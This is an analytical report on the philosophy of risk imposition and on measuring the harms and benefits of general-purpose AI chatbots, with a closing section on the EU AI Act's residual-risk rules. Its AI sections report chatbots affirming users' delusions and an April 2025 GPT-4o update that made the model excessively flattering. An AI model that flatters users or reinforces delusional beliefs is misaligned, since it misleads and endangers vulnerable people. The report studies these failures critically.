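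In her later book *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) describes a landowner who throws a log into the highway. A neighbour who walks that way every morning sees it in time and is unhurt. If everyone had a right against every risk, the landowner would also have wronged a man who was in Hong Kong that day, because the man might have flown home and tripped over the log. Limiting the right to high risks doesn't help much. The neighbour might have suffered a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there is no single harm whose probability we could call high or low. Thomson concludes that endangering people can be wrong even when it violates none of their rights. Playing Russian roulette on a man who never finds out is wrong because it imposes a high risk of death for no good reason.

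Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, shows how awkward any cut-off between high and low risks would be. Suppose people have a right against risks of death above 1 in 500,000. Someone puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. The risk is only 1 in 600,000, but the act is still outrageous. A cut-off also rewards people for spreading danger around. Dumping a chemical in a pond might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming the one neighbour who uses it, while dumping it in a river carries a 1 in a million chance for each of a million people downstream. Only the pond would violate anyone's right, although the chance that the river harms somebody is

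1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent

The philosopher David McCarthy accepts a right against every risk, however small, but holds that a good enough reason can justify infringing it. Smith objects that this would let trivial reasons justify infringing rights. Making toast carries a tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbour, and few people think that wanting toast could justify infringing anyone's rights. McCarthy also argues that the roulette player, unlike the person making toast, intends to impose the risk. But a man with a broken toaster might be offered toast for firing one of the 100,000 revolvers at a stranger. He would only want the toast, yet he would be hardly any better than someone who enjoys the danger.

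Smith proposes separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A revolver that fires when the loaded chamber comes round is working normally, whereas a toaster has to malfunction to start a fire. If this is right, a numerical limit cannot by itself settle whether a risk is acceptable, because the two harms could be equally probable.

### A vaccine that saves 1,000 people and kills one

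Suppose a disease will kill 1,000 of a city's million residents. A vaccine would prevent all of these deaths but would kill one other person, who would have survived the disease. Nobody knows in advance who would die in either case. If everyone gets the vaccine, each resident's chance of dying falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

The simplest argument for the vaccine is its total expected benefit. The city saves 999 lives on balance, so it should go ahead. This reasoning is most reliable for large programmes. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a region that expects 400 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are optional and 300 if they are compulsory. With so many accidents, luck largely evens out, and making belts compulsory will save about 100 people a year. Luck does not even out for a single rare event. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people has half the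 expected deaths of a 1 in 10 chance of killing one, but nobody can be confident that choosing it once will turn out better.

Adding up lives also ignores who gains and who loses. The city would have to use the vaccine even if it killed 999 people to save 1,000 others. Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him. It is debatable whether fairness to one man justifies about nine more expected deaths, but most people would give it some weight.

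#### Judging before the outcome

Contractualism takes account of how gains and losses are shared. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. People object on their own behalf, and we compare these objections one to one, so a million people's headaches cannot outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about whether an objection should depend on a person's prospects before the risk is taken or on what eventually happens to them.

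Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a risk by how it affects each person's prospects. The vaccine improves every resident's prospects, including those of the person who turns out to be unlucky and dies, so nobody has reason to object to it.

Now suppose a test shows that the vaccine will kill one particular woman, who cannot avoid exposure because the weakened virus in the vaccine spreads through the air. She faces certain death if the city goes ahead, while each of the other residents faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death if it does not. Her objection is therefore the strongest, and the city must let 1,000 people die. This result is strange because the city could have made the programme permissible by not doing the test.

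Waiting for more information before judging a risk creates a different problem. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, discusses two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. In the first, a town lets its ambulances speed, which saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm accepts this, because people often take small risks to improve their chances of survival. In the second, a pedestrian is in the road, and five patients will die if the driver brakes. Kamm thinks the town still should not prevent the driver from braking, since at that moment the pedestrian no longer has any interest in the trade-off. James Lenman, another contractualist, similarly argues that, plausibly, a policy must be acceptable at every time to be acceptable at any time. It is hard to see how a policy of letting ambulances speed could meet that condition.

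Fried, a law professor at Stanford, argues more generally that when a risk is spread evenly, the option that gives each person the best prospects also produces roughly the greatest total benefit. Contractualists who judge by prospects have then returned, indirectly, to adding up gains and losses. Fried accepts that their method gives different answers when the danger falls mainly on a few people, but regards such cases as exceptions. They are more common among the risks that regulators examine most closely. For example, the neighbours of a chemical plant bear most of the danger from an explosion and get only a small share of the profits.

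#### Judging after the outcome

Fried reads Scanlon as judging a principle by how people actually fare under it. Someone the vaccine kills can then object to dying, rather than just to a 1 in a million chance of dying. But each of the 1,000 people who would die without the vaccine has an equally strong objection to doing nothing. The vaccine is therefore justified, but only because Scanlon lets the larger number of people break a tie between equally strong objections.

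The result is different if the disease only causes a week of fever. Nobody's fever is as bad as a death, so the one victim could reject the vaccine however many fevers it prevented. The same reasoning would rule out roads, bridges and most building work, since each eventually kills someone while giving others smaller benefits. Fried calls this "moral gridlock", a phrase from the economist John Broome.

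Scanlon avoids gridlock by treating accidents differently. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station and will be in severe pain for an hour unless engineers interrupt a World Cup match for 20 minutes. Scanlon thinks they must rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Yet he would let a company build new transmission towers to improve reception if it takes adequate precautions and the builders consent, even though the work will probably injure some of them just as badly.

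Fried argues that the only real difference between harming someone and exposing them to a risk is how much we know. No act is certain to harm anyone, since even a loaded gun can misfire. Whether a harm seems certain also depends on how we describe the act. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and doctors give it to 10 million people, we can describe the programme as imposing a tiny risk on each person or as causing about ten deaths. She accuses Lenman of letting this choice of description affect his moral conclusions, because he judges a single car journey by its tiny risk but holds a government setting speed limits to a stricter standard.

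Lenman's distinction is easier to defend than Fried allows, because a government can see the pattern across millions of journeys and change it, while one driver cannot. But Fried's main criticism is persuasive, since Lenman himself finds it difficult in *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008) to say what makes imposing a harm "direct" in a way that imposing a risk of the same harm is not.

#### A fair practice

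In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) begins with a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. On his view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social practice of taking risks that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, put up with the danger from each other's cars. The vaccine meets this condition because everyone who bears the risk of a fatal reaction also gets the protection.

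Suppose instead that 100,000 residents are naturally immune to the disease, and that the spreading vaccine virus will kill one of them. Each immune resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying and gains nothing. The city still saves 999 lives on balance. Contractualists who compare prospects would probably allow the vaccine too, because each of the other 900,000 residents has a 1 in 900 chance of dying without it and so has a much stronger objection. Hansson's criterion would also require the immune residents to benefit from the wider practice, perhaps because their neighbours accept similar risks from other programmes that protect the immune residents.

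This comes closest to how people justify traffic to one another. Its weakness is that someone must decide which activities belong to one practice. People who live beside a polluting factory lose if we consider the factory alone, but may gain if we include everything that industry provides. Hansson noticed a similar problem with adding up expected benefits. Officials may give protecting workers from radiation a different priority depending on whether they group that risk with other radiation hazards or with other workplace dangers.

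### What consent adds

A resident who chooses the injection after hearing about the risk has consented to the risk, but the immune residents have not, and asking everyone in a city of a million would be impractical. Hansson points out that requiring everyone's actual consent would let you veto his driving in your town and him veto your coal fire, creating "a society of stalemates".

Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to under fair conditions. But cautious people would reject gambles that bolder people would take, and there is no accepted rule for deciding between them. If we assume that everyone has the same attitude to risk, that assumption largely determines which risks they would accept, and their agreement adds little to the justification.

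Consent therefore cannot justify most risks to bystanders, though it can justify higher risks for people with a real choice. This could be a defence of HSE's practice of tolerating ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, because workers are paid and can leave. The defence is weaker in a town with one employer. Fried makes the related point that we cannot decide how much the consent of Scanlon's builders matters without also judging whether the risk was reasonable to ask them to take.

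### Does compensation make a risk permissible?

Compensation is often part of the case for allowing risky activities. Fried treats compensation as a separate question, because what we owe people after harming them doesn't settle whether we should have endangered them.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* finds a gap in the view that judges a risk by people's prospects in advance. If the vaccine was a good bargain for everyone beforehand, it is unclear why the city owes the victim anything. Residents might want a compensation fund as a kind of insurance, but then the family would have a claim only because the fund existed. Most people think the city should create the fund because it owes the family something.

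The city could pay each immune resident in advance for bearing a 1 in 100,000 risk, which would come to about £23 each at HSE's value for preventing a death. This would improve their prospects and might make the programme fair to them, although the city would still be trading their safety for money without their consent. Paying the family after a death can repair part of the harm, but it does nothing for the person who died and cannot justify imposing the risk.

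Compensation can do more for lesser injuries. A driver who can pay for a broken fence or a few weeks of lost wages can restore most of what the victim lost. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends a principle under which it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. The principle would make the ability to pay a condition of acting. A company whose accident could flood ten towns might have no right to operate, even if it satisfied every safety rule, because it could never rebuild the towns.

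Compensation also requires identifying the victims, which may be impossible. In another of Hansson's examples, 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. About 15 of them fall ill, about ten of whom would have done so anyway, and no test can distinguish the two groups. A fund could pay all 15 in full or give each a third of the full amount, but it could not pay only the five whom the chemical harmed.

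*Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (2022) suggests a broader reason for paying. Many of the risks that social insurance covers result from how a society has chosen to organise itself, rather than from simple misfortune. This supports helping all 15 patients, since society chose to allow the chemical. However, the argument only supports sharing the burden of a risk and doesn't help decide how large that risk may be.

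### The argument behind each legal device

Permitted risk is justified mainly as a fair practice, in which people accept the ordinary dangers of activities that also benefit them. ALARP weighs total costs and benefits, with extra weight given to the people in danger. HSE's upper limits are based on each person's objection to bearing too high a risk, however much others would gain. Comparing an activity with the one it replaces is based on the principle that people's prospects should be no worse than before. No-fault compensation is based on fairness after the outcome, because those who gain from an activity owe something to the few it injures.

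### Does a numerical limit put a price on life?

A common objection to numerical limits is that they put a price on human life. If a regulator allows a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 in a city of a million people, it accepts up to ten deaths a year. Suppose that tightening the limit to 1 in a million would prevent nine of those deaths and cost £90 million a year. A regulator that refuses because of the cost has in effect decided that preventing a death is not worth £10 million. Many people think it is wrong to weigh a life against money.

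The usual reply is that refusing to state a number doesn't avoid the choice. A government that sets a speed limit without any calculation still accepts some deaths for the sake of faster journeys, but nobody can check whether it has been consistent or careless. People make such choices for themselves when they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. They accept a very small chance of death, which is different from selling their lives.

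The reply is strong for small risks spread among many people, but it does not extend to a known person in immediate danger. Kamm accepts that it might be reasonable for everyone to take a small risk of dying from a rare disease so that society can spend its money on headache cures. But she thinks it could still be wrong to cure millions of headaches rather than treat a patient who is now dying of that disease.

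The objection is also wrong about upper limits such as HSE's, which exist to stop other people's benefits from outweighing a very high risk to one person.

### Who may set the level

Thomson's example of a landowner who throws a log into the highway helps explain why a public authority has to set the level of acceptable risk. She doubts that the small risk to the neighbour made the act wrong, and points instead to the fact that throwing logs into the highway is illegal. The law exists partly because the danger would grow sharply if everyone were free to do it. If the town had set aside a stretch of highway for dumping, she thinks, the landowner would have done nothing wrong by using it, even though the neighbour walked there every day. When each act adds very little to a large danger, people need a common rule, and no individual can make one for everyone else.

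Who should make the rule depends partly on which argument for imposing risks is correct. If only total benefit mattered, one could argue for leaving the decision to whoever can estimate that benefit best. The contractualist arguments support giving it to a body that must answer to the people exposed, and Hansson's supports a body that can consider many activities together. On all of these grounds, a company is a poor choice to decide about its own product, because it profits from the risk and sees only its own part of the total. Under the German Constitutional Court's Kalkar decision, parliament decides whether to allow the activity and a specialised agency sets and revises the precautions, which fits the arguments better.

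Experts are essential to deciding which risks are justified, but Hansson argues against leaving the decision to them, because they are sometimes wrong, and for everyone else that possibility may be the largest part of the risk. He also distinguishes the risks that people accept from those that are acceptable. Regulators most often propose limits of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million for deadly risks. These limits describe what people have been willing to tolerate and do not follow from any moral argument.

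An authority also cannot always tell whether an activity meets the limit. Hansson estimates that studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if the disease becomes at least about 10 per cent more common. Lung cancer and heart disease each have a lifetime risk of roughly 1 in 10, so a product could kill an extra 1 in every 100 users by causing one of these diseases without researchers noticing. That death rate would be 1,000 times a limit of 1 in 100,000.

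## Counting the harms and benefits of general-purpose AI

Checking whether a product meets a risk limit requires counting the harm it does. For a driverless taxi, this gives a rate, such as Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. A general-purpose chatbot has no standard kind of accident and no obvious unit of use comparable to a mile.

Two chatbots could be equally good at every task and still have different overall failure rates if people use them for different things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent, while programming was a small share. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, and found that technical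 work such as software development accounted for about 40 per cent of use.

### From 0.15 per cent to 1.2 million people

Some of the most detailed figures that any developer has published concern mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these percentages into people, using the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time:

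800,000,000 × 0.15% = 1,200,000 people a week

800,000,000 × 0.07% = 560,000 people a week

These figures, including the 0.15 per cent, measure exposure, meaning how many people in a dangerous state of mind were talking to ChatGPT. They do not show whether it helped or harmed them. In American government surveys, about 5 per cent of adults say that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with 800 million users will have many such people among them.

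Getting from exposure to harm takes two more numbers:

harm = people exposed × chance of a bad response × chance that a bad response causes harm

OpenAI published partial information about the first of these chances and none about the second. It estimated that an update to its model had cut bad responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent, but did not give the rate before the update. If 10 per cent of the 1.2 million people had been getting a bad response each week, the update reduced their number from 120,000 to 42,000. If the rate had been 1 per cent, the number fell from 12,000 to 4,200.

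OpenAI did give absolute scores on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model responded acceptably in 91 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for its predecessor. But OpenAI deliberately chose conversations likely to make the model fail, so we cannot multiply the remaining 9 per cent by 1.2 million.

### What counts as a failure

Someone also has to decide which responses are bad. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations, and the experts agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two people rating responses as good or bad by coin toss would agree half the time. If experts disagree on about a quarter of the hard cases, the choice of raters could determine whether a chatbot meets a limit of one bad response in 100.

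Context makes it harder to judge whether a response is a failure. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes ChatGPT users whose delusions grew as the chatbot affirmed them. Playing along with a story about a destined soulmate is a failure if the user believes it but good service if the user is writing a novel, even though the chatbot's words may be the same in both cases.

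Failures are also hard to find. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Developers therefore rely on software to flag the worrying ones. Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other messages. About 1,000 of its 1,090 flags will be false alarms. If a company reported the number of flags as the number of messages showing these signs, its figure would be about 11 times too high.

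The opposite error is probably more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described tests of a new teenage mode that was supposed to notify parents about dangerous chats. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and received no alerts. If OpenAI counted dangerous conversations by the alerts sent, it would have missed all of these.

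Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reading the conversations of people already known to have come to harm. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on one such analysis, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. This is good evidence that the failure happens and what it looks like, but we can't use it to estimate how common the failure is, because the researchers started with delusional users.

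### What would have happened otherwise

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Whether ChatGPT contributed to her death depends partly on what she would have done without it, which nobody can now find out. If she would have told her therapist, the chatbot may have done harm just by being easier to talk to, even if its replies were kind and sensible. But she might have told nobody, in which case it may have made nothing worse but missed a chance to help her.

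For large groups, we could settle the question if we knew how often the chatbot makes errors, what people would otherwise have done, and how often that would have led to errors. Suppose that a chatbot wrongly reassures 2 per cent of people who ask about a worrying symptom, that doctors wrongly reassure 1 per cent, and that 5 per cent of people who look the symptom up online wrongly reassure themselves. The chatbot doubles the number of errors if everyone would otherwise have seen a doctor, but cuts it by more than half if everyone would otherwise have searched online. The number stays the same if 75 per cent would have seen a doctor and the rest would have searched online, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%.

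Developers rarely know that share, and it may change as people get used to asking a chatbot first. Some users would have done nothing without the chatbot, and for them even a mediocre answer might be an improvement, or it might cause needless worry.

A randomised trial would avoid the guesswork by giving some people access to a chatbot and withholding it from others, but for rare harms it would have to be enormous. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent change in that rate with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 12 million people in each group for a year. OpenAI has enough users for this, but it has no reliable way to learn which of them have died, and it could not stop the people without access from using another company's chatbot.

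### Choosing what to divide by

OpenAI's figures look quite different depending on whether one counts users or messages.

| Divided by | Signs of suicidal planning or intent | Signs of psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| Users active in a week | 0.15% (about 1 in 670) | 0.07% (about 1 in 1,400) |
| Messages | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

Suppose a regulator required signs of suicidal planning to appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. ChatGPT would fail if each user counted as a case and pass if each message did, even though the message figure uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs. The rate per message also falls when users with no such thoughts send more messages. With 2.5 billion messages sent daily, 0.05 per cent of messages is still 1.25 million a day.

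The period matters even more, because HSE states its limits on individual risk per year and the 0.15 per cent figure is weekly. The yearly share of users who show signs of suicidal planning could be anywhere from 0.15 per cent, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8 per cent (52 × 0.15%), if they are different people each week.

Even the number of users is uncertain. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that an earlier OpenAI study used browser cookies to count people who had not logged in, so someone with a phone and a laptop could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses this method. If 1.8 million users were in danger, the rate would be 0.15 per cent with 1.2 billion users but 0.2 per cent with 900 million.

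For a system with many uses, the rate can also depend on the mix of uses. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations with a severe potential for "reality distortion", in which the chatbot might leave someone with seriously false beliefs. It found them in about 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Cases where the distortion had actually happened were much rarer. Software development conversations carried minimal risk of reality distortion.

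Suppose that 40 million of the 100 million daily conversations are about software, and that programmers double their use. The total rises to 140 million, the number of risky conversations stays at 76,000, and the rate falls to 0.054 per cent. The chatbot appears almost 30 per cent safer, although nobody who asks it about their relationships or beliefs is any safer than before. A company could therefore meet a threshold without improving the chatbot.

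A separate rate for each kind of use, such as wrong answers per 1,000 questions about medicine doses, would be much more informative than an overall average. But the developer would have to sort conversations reliably and decide how many categories to have. Each new category gives the developer another chance to hide a bad result in a larger group.

### Adding up unlike harms

A single failure threshold requires a way to combine deaths with frauds and bad advice. The standard method is to put a money value on each, as HSE does. Here are two imaginary models, with the harm each does per billion conversations.

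| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2 | 1 |
| Frauds costing £1,000 each | 500 | 3,000 |
| Wrong answers costing £50 each | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Total cost at HSE's value for a death | £5.5 million | £6.3 million |

Model A causes twice as many deaths as Model B, but it does less total harm if each death is valued at HSE's figure of £2,264,000. US transport officials use a value of more than $13 million, or roughly £10 million. At £10 million, Model A does £21 million of harm and Model B does £14 million. The ranking changes at £3 million, not far above HSE's figure. A regulator could therefore reverse its verdict on which model is safer by changing the value it assigns to a death, without any new evidence about either model.

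Other harms don't fit into the table. Discrimination usually shows up only in comparisons between groups. Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to shortlist job applicants, and it accepts 20 per cent of one group but 16 per cent of an equally qualified group of 1,000. About 40 people in the second group have lost an interview they should have had. Each rejection may look reasonable on its own, and nobody can identify which 40 applicants should have been shortlisted.

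Lost trust is even harder to count, because no single answer causes it. One fake news photograph barely affects whether people believe real ones, but a hundred million might affect it a lot. A failure rate per answer is a good measure of total harm only if the harm is proportional to the number of failures, which doesn't seem to be true here.

Tran uses Louis Pauly's classification of risks, by complexity and response time, to explain why some of these harms are easier to manage. Insurers can price simple risks with an easily identified victim and loss, such as a business losing money because a chatbot invented a fact. They do much worse with slow, diffuse harms such as environmental damage. General-purpose AI can cause harms of every type, so an estimate that covers only the insurable ones could leave out most of the damage.

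### What the public records capture

The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced public collection, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, supported by about 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT in a single week that month. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap suggests that much could go wrong in private conversations without entering a public record.

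An incident is not a standard unit either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the definitions in the two best-known databases. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, builds its monitor from news articles and separates incidents, which led to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. The same near miss could therefore be an incident in one database and a hazard in the other. An entry may also involve one victim or several thousand.

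Public health researchers have long dealt with incomplete counts, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* adapts their methods. It allows for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google searches to estimate how much of a rise in reports comes from public attention. To turn incident counts into rates, it also uses measures of how widely a technology is used. Self-driving cars have official mileage records. For deepfakes, the paper uses the number of "stars" that programmers gave to popular deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, although stars show how many people liked the software rather than how many fake videos they made with it.

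News coverage also favours certain kinds of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from three public databases that rely mostly on English-language sources. According to the paper, sudden, shocking events are more likely to become news than a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot. Every account came from a journalist, a regulator, a platform or a party to a lawsuit, and none came from a child describing the harm first-hand.

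Investigators need more than a news story to explain an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases contain no activity logs or details of how the system worked. Developers have that information about their own products, but outsiders cannot check a developer's analysis unless the company shares its records.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors in filings to the American securities regulator. The comparison leaves out private companies, a large gap because the study linked more incidents to OpenAI than to any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Even when a filing mentions the right type of risk, it may not describe the incident. If a filing doesn't mention the risk, the incident may have cost the company nothing, however much it harmed the victim.

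Voluntary disclosures tend to describe use. OpenAI published its first report on teenage users in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) reports that fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. That could still be almost 20,000 in every million teenage users, and the figure doesn't measure how any of them were affected.

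Reporting laws may eventually improve these records. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. But a provider may not learn of a death, because the family may not connect it with a chatbot or tell the company. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. An operator that got better at recognising people in danger would make more referrals, which would make its figures look worse.

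### Measuring the benefits

Economists can estimate how much people value a free product by offering them money to give it up. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported that American users of generative AI wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month, and estimated its total value to Americans at about $97 billion a year.

This method captures small conveniences that no other statistic would record, but it counts whatever users want, regardless of their reasons. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages would demand a large payment to give it up. So would someone who had become emotionally dependent on it, and in the worst cases their high valuation might be a symptom of harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

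Studies of work have firmer results. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had the assistant with those who did not have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced agents gained most, while the quality of the most experienced agents' work fell slightly. The study is well designed, but it covers one job and an early model, so it may be of little use for judging current systems. Chatterji and colleagues also found that more than 70 per cent of ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, and a study of employees cannot measure the benefit of that use.

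Researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, studied 39,849 patient visits in Nairobi in 2025. Independent doctors judged that clinicians with an AI tool that checked their decisions made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. This is encouraging, particularly where specialists are scarce. However, the researchers did not find a clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. The tool's users were also trained clinicians who could reject its suggestions, a check that is missing when someone asks a chatbot at home.

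Most of the evidence on home use comes from asking people whether they liked the advice. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 92.7 per cent of those said it had helped. They may well be right, but they might have said the same about a chatbot that agreed with everything they said.

Even perfect estimates of benefit would not settle how much harm is acceptable. Medical device rules can balance risk against benefit fairly well because the patient who bears the risk usually gets the benefit too. The same is roughly true of someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot that has often helped them before. But much of the harm from AI falls on people other than the user. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal.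 The falsehood would have been just as damaging if he had never used a chatbot, and other people's gains, such as faster work by customer support agents, did not compensate him for it.

Subtracting the cost of AI fraud from the $97 billion would treat a pensioner's loss as offset by a student's easier homework. Anyone setting a threshold should therefore count harms to users separately from harms to non-users, and apply a stricter standard to the latter.

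### One update, a billion users

Everyone who uses the same AI model is exposed to the same faults, like the passengers of a driverless taxi fleet. But if one doctor gives bad advice about a medicine, another doctor may still give good advice.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it excessively flattering. The company withdrew the update within days. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. The flattery was merely annoying for most people, but it was more dangerous for anyone who was having delusions or wanted to stop taking their medication. A very large number of people used the same over-agreeable model that week.

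Updates can also greatly improve a chatbot's behaviour. The model update OpenAI described in October 2025 raised the share of acceptable responses from 27 to 92 per cent on the company's test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. But a single update can make behaviour much worse, so a failure rate averaged over the previous year is weak evidence about the model people will be using next week.

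Incident records can hide a shared cause. If 50 businesses build products on one model and an update makes all of them give dangerous advice, a database may list 50 incidents at 50 companies. *Whose Risks Count?* linked incidents to the company that provided or deployed the system, but not to the supplier of a model inside it. The paper found that including those suppliers did not change its results about company filings, but anyone looking for correlated failures would need to know who they were.

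Releasing an update in stages limits the harm it can do if it is faulty. Suppose an update would seriously harm one user in 100,000 each week. If a billion people get it at once, 10,000 are seriously harmed in the first week. If the developer starts with 1 per cent of them, 100 are. Users still on the old model also give the developer a comparison group it would otherwise lack, though they can't show how the update compares with having no chatbot.

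The developer still has to notice those 100 people. If one in 20 complains, it will receive five complaints from 10 million users and may not recognise the pattern. Slow harms are harder to catch. A user might take six months to become dependent on a chatbot, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

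## How current AI rules and company policies define acceptable risk

Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that shortlists job applicants or assesses who should get a loan, to keep residual risk at a level "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes that judgment or how much risk is too much.

### The AI Act's residual-risk test

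In practice, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) makes the judgement. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider also checks its own compliance before selling the system, though national authorities can investigate later.

The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the order in which a provider must take precautions. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give the businesses that use the system the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The article also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand, but the Act lets each provider choose its own.

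Suppose two companies sell software that shortlists job applicants. Before testing, one decides that its program may wrongly reject up to 5 per cent of qualified applicants, and the other sets its limit at 1 per cent. If each program just meets its maker's limit, both companies can record the residual risk as acceptable, although the first program will wrongly reject 5,000 of every 100,000 qualified applicants and the second 1,000. An authority could object that 5 per cent is inappropriate for hiring, but it would have no official figure to cite.

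The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", as makers of medical devices must. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, especially if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits, and made the value judgements involved more explicit. They also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say, because a company has little legitimacy when it privately judges other people's safety.

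The adopted text keeps the Parliament's standard of technical feasibility but drops its requirement that the judgement be reasonable, so it is unclear whether a provider may refuse a precaution because of its cost. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the test in light of proportionality and ALARP, which would allow a refusal if the cost were grossly disproportionate. This reading is sensible, and many companies will probably behave that way whatever the law means. But a precaution can be technically feasible and ruinously expensive, so the wording is closer to the device rules, which disregard the manufacturer's costs.

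No court has had to settle this, because the duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One of the main reasons was that European standards bodies were late with the harmonised standards the Commission had requested, including one on risk management. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers.

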